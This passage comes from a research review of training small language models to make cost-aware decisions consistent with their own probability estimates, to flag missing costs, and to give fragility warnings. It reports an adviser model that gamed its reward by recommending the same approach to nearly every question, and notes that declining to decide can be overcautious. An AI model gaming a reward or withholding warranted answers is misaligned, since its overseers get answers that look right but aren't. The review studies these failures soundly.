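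The six models came from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families and had 2 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers first asked each model five times for the probability of the event, without mentioning costs, and averaged the answers. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on example answers) to repeat that average when given the costs and to choose the option with the lower expected cost. The examples never included the real outcomes. Some contained only the final answer, and others also showed the reasoning.

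Before training, when the models had to answer directly, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Mentioning costs also moved that probability by 0.16 to 0.24 on average, beyond what chance variation would explain. A shift of that size could raise patient B's probability from 0.12 to above the threshold of 0.20. Training on direct answers reduced the shift to between 0.02 and 0.12 and made every model's decisions more consistent.

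The training transferred well to new subjects. For five of the six models, the error rate on unfamiliar subjects was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar ones. The training transferred less well to new ways of describing the costs. When it had left out a whole type of description, such as bets and trades, models trained on direct answers still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions. Training with reasoning brought the error rate below 2% on familiar descriptions for three of the larger models, but on unfamiliar types, three models did worse than they had before training, when they were only prompted to reason step by step.

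In a second experiment, half the cases lacked one or both costs. In the student's case, the researchers replaced the cost of unnecessary support with a statement that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The new sentence was about as long as the old one, so a model couldn't use the prompt's length to detect that a cost was missing. The model had to give a probability, name any missing costs, and make a decision only if both costs were present.

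| System | Identified which cost was missing, if any | Got the whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 11–43% | 30% at most |
| Untrained, with reasoning or a worked example | 87% at most | About 70% for the larger models |
| Trained on direct answers | 85–99.7% | 78–94% |
| Two trained models together | Same as above | 88–99% for five of the six |

A model that always answered that nothing was missing would have scored 50% in the first column. The untrained models scored lower than that when they answered directly.

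The trained models were good at spotting a missing cost but still chose the wrong option in 12% to 27% of the cases where both costs were given. Yamin and colleagues therefore split the work between two models. The first checks whether both costs are present and stops if either is missing. Otherwise it passes the case to the second, which was trained only on complete cases and chooses the option. For the smallest Gemma model, the pair was slightly less accurate than one model doing both jobs.

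### What the training leaves out

A model can be coherent without being accurate. One that estimates every patient's risk at 5% and consistently acts on that figure would score perfectly on the measures Yamin and colleagues use. Their training preserves the model's existing probability estimates, so a developer would need to improve those estimates separately, for example with a calibration reward.

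None of these studies trained a model to state a flip point. Yamin and colleagues' models learn to name the missing cost and then decline to decide, which can be too cautious. If a model puts the student's chance of dropping out at 80% and failing to intervene costs 1,000, the missing cost of unnecessary support changes the choice only above 0.80 × 1,000 / 0.20, or 4,000. If that cost is plausibly between 50 and 500, the recommendation is robust and the model should give it. If it could plausibly exceed 4,000, the model could answer, "Offer support unless unnecessary support would cost more than 4,000." The training examples already contain the two numbers needed to calculate the flip point, so it would be easy to add. Whether models would learn to state it reliably is unknown.

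The results may not carry over to the largest models, because most of the models tested had 12 billion parameters or fewer. CLEAT's advantage held from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, but the strongest current models are far larger. In Yamin and colleagues' study, three of the larger models contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of decisions when they reasoned first, so training had less to improve. The strongest current models may need even less help with the arithmetic, though in the emergency study some of them adjusted too little to the stated costs.

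Training can also teach a system to give the same warning regardless of the question. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes a model that learned to advise another AI agent on financial questions. Each run of the agent took about four minutes and cost about a dollar, so the researchers rewarded the adviser for matching a teacher's advice instead of for the agent's results. The reward rose from 0.57 to 0.74 during training, but the adviser had learned to recommend the same approach for almost every question, because that alone earned two-thirds of the available credit for choosing an approach.

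A reward for warnings that resemble an expert's could have the same result. Suppose one patient in ten is like B, the rest are like A, and each warning places a burden of 0.05 on the reader. Warning only about patients like B gains 0.009 per patient on average, while warning about everyone loses 0.036, even though it flags every fragile recommendation. The reward should therefore subtract the burden of every warning, and the training data should include plenty of patients like A, whose records have gaps that don't matter.

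### Training or outside code

Alternatively, the model can supply the probabilities and ordinary code can calculate whether to warn. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent for household tasks works similarly, and it satisfied more preferences with fewer questions than an agent trained to ask them. That trained agent had learned to imitate a system that already knew the user's preferences, so the result isn't evidence against training on the value of a question.

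CLEAT's results favour training. Huang and colleagues adapted Dong and colleagues' calculation to their 4-billion-parameter model, and the trained agent beat the adapted calculation in all ten settings. Model size may explain this result, since the household agent's 70-billion-parameter model probably gave the calculation better probabilities. Each team also built or adapted some of the rival methods it tested, which may have favoured its own.

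Outside code can also seem better at timing requests for advice than it is. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) describes a controller for an agent learning to move around a simulated room. The controller requested advice from a language model only when the advice's predicted value, minus a safety margin, exceeded its price. On one task, the agent did slightly better than with no advice, and it made about 75 requests instead of 3,400. But making the same number of requests early in each episode worked just as well. The benefit came from asking rarely, and the study did not show that the controller picked the right moments. On a second task, advice brought no measurable benefit, but the controller requested it about 60 times.

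Code has a clear advantage in the final step of a fragility warning, finding the flip point. Given a probability, a plausible range and how bad each outcome would be, this takes a line of arithmetic that code will get right every time. Yamin and colleagues' specialist model still made the wrong choice in 2% to 18% of the cases it received. With code, a clinic can also change how it weighs the outcomes or the burden of asking a question without retraining anything.

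Models are worth training for the tasks code can't do: reading a patient's record, noticing that a cost is missing from a paragraph of text, and estimating how likely B's parents are to have had the disease. In Yamin and colleagues' system, a developer could keep the first model, have the second extract the costs from the text, and have code make the decision and calculate the flip point. They did not test this design. It would still depend on the second model understanding unfamiliar descriptions of the costs, which was the weakest point of their training.
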